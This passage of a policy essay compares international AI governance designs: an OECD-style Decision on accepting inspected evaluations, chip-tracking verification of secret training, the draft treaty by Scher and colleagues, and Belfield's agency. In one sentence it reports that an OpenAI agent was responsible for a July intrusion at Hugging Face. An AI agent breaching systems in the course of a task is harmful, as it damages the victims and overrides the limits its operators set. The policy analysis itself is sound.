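Several breaches of the Decision would be easy to detect. A developer would complain if a regulator wrongly rejected its report, and peer reviewers could find a country that had stopped inspecting its evaluators. It would be harder to detect a developer that gave the evaluator one model and released another. The evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and an inspector could later compare it with the model in use. Developers update their models often, so the rules would have to say which changes require a new evaluation.

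Incident reporting depends more on the companies. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that its agent was responsible. According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The EU did not yet have its enforcement powers, but even with them it would need developers, victims or whistleblowers to come forward. A government with a duty to warn others can only pass on the information it receives.

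Any limit on training would require a way to detect secret training, but a Decision on accepting evaluations would not. Most proposals for detecting it rely on tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them.

Belfield describes one method in which auditors send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. If such a run occupied a fifth of the chips in a data centre, ten independent checks would have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of reaching at least one chip in the run. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips involved, not on the size of the data centre. But a busy chip may be doing something permitted, and auditors can challenge only the chips they know about.

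*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would begin by locating AI chips through supply records, power consumption, intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers. More than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, could operate together only in monitored facilities. Even at full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit for a training run. They could perform 10²² operations, the treaty's threshold for monitoring, in about a week.

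Finding the chips may be the hardest part. American officials have had trouble tracking even their own country's exports. In the autumn of 2026, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

Research on verification is promising but unfinished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent approaches: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Combining several approaches would make cheating harder, because a cheat would have to defeat them all. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. The premise about detection is therefore reasonable for inspected evaluations and much weaker for secret training.

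### The price of breaking the rules

Mutual acceptance of evaluations has a built-in penalty for breaches. If one country's inspectors were lenient with a national champion, the other adopters could stop accepting that country's evaluations, and the company would have to test its models again abroad. The penalty would fall on the company that gained from the breach, and the other governments would lose little by imposing it. It would not work against a country that had no evaluators and refused to accept foreign reports, because that country would have no recognition to lose.

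National penalties would have to deter the developers. The largest fine for a breach of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If the company could gain €400 million by releasing a model before completing its evaluation, this fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above two-thirds. Exclusion from the European market could be a much stronger threat if the EU were willing to do without the model.

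These penalties can do little about a model that a company never sells. A developer might keep its strongest model for research, or a government might use one for its armed forces, and neither would need foreign regulators to accept an evaluation. So the final premise holds for companies that want to sell their models in adopting countries, where complying is also cheaper than testing separately for each regulator. It fails where the gain from a breach is speed or military power.

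### Two rival designs

Scher and colleagues start with the states whose participation matters most, the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council and could add other members. A coalition of all the parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. A technical body would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve each one in writing before it began. The parties would also restrict research that could make the limits ineffective.

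The Council would decide by consensus, so either of the two could veto any change. The draft treaty's ban would already be in force, so a veto would keep it in place, whereas a veto in an OECD negotiation leaves every country free to continue as before. Consensus preserves whatever rule applies when members disagree, which here would be a strict one. A single inspector could likewise stop a training run by refusing to approve it.

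But the veto could also prevent the Council from tightening the limits. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what had taken 9 × 10²⁴, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time. The head of the technical body could lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The restrictions on research are meant to slow the growth in what the limit allows, but verifying what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips.

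The limits are also strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist and propose working toward the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

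Other countries could join as parties without a seat on the Council. Those that declined would lose access to advanced chips and face pressure ranging from sanctions to the disruption of dangerous projects. This makes the design less voluntary than an OECD Decision, which does not penalize countries that abstain.

Belfield's proposal lies between the OECD approach and the draft treaty. National regulators would at first require developers to assess the risks before a large training run, and later require them to get approval for it. Auditors would check data centres, and a developer would need permission to release a high-risk model. An international agency would make these national systems consistent and monitor whether countries followed the agreed safeguards. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, giving countries without frontier developers a reason to take part.

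The agency could grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes, starting with joint evaluations and moving gradually to inspections of data centres. A hypothetical OECD Decision could cover much of that early work. Belfield's chip agreement would then penalise countries without certified regulation by denying them advanced chips. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique identity, and auditors would track the chip from owner to owner.

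| Design | Who decides | What it binds states to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical OECD Decision | All members by consensus, with a right to abstain | Accept inspected evaluations and share warnings | Does not limit training or require tests |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China by consensus | Ban large training runs and restrict research | Depends on a political will that does not exist |
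| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | An agency certifies national regulation | Regulate frontier AI as a condition of importing chips | Works poorly against states that control the chips |

Both rival designs work by controlling chips, so they give the countries that supply the chips considerable influence over all other countries. Hatz reports that critics have made the same complaint about the nuclear regime, which divides the world into states that are allowed nuclear weapons and states that are not. Sharing benefits more widely would help answer the complaint but would not remove the inequality.

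### Soft law, procedures or limits

The case for relying on soft law is that it can be adopted faster than binding rules. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025 without an international treaty, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under the White House accord, companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No bill in Congress would have comparable effects so soon. The accord also includes the leading American developers, whereas the United States might not join a binding agreement.

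The weakness of soft law is that a company can water down a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, argues that the profit motive and competition between companies and countries make self-regulation hard to sustain. Auditors can reveal which companies are less careful but cannot make them wait. Soft law is therefore useful for developing methods and collecting experience, but it is a poor substitute for binding law when safety requires a costly delay.

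Binding procedural duties fit an opt-in consensus body best. They are clear enough for a breach to be identified, they leave the most contentious decisions to each government, and companies gain from mutual acceptance. They could start with the EU, Britain, Japan and other willing countries, and remain open to the United States and China. A duty to share incident reports could use existing domestic laws. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Governments could agree on how quickly to warn one another after receiving a report, even if their reporting deadlines differed.

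Such duties could do harm if governments assumed a model was safe because it had completed the required procedure. If evaluators competed for business, developers might choose the most lenient one and use its report everywhere. Inspections and peer review would reduce this risk, and regulators could still reject a model after accepting its test results. The direct safety benefit would still be modest until more countries required evaluations and had the power and will to act on the findings.

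Binding limits could reduce the danger much more, but an OECD-style body is a poor place to create them. A limit on training needs the United States and China, and neither would let a committee of other countries set it. The two could instead agree directly, with each free to stop cooperating if the other cheated, and bring in other countries later. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in restraint, and a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding. A serious incident might produce that understanding quickly, and negotiators would then need tested methods and trained inspectors, which a more modest agreement could already have supplied.
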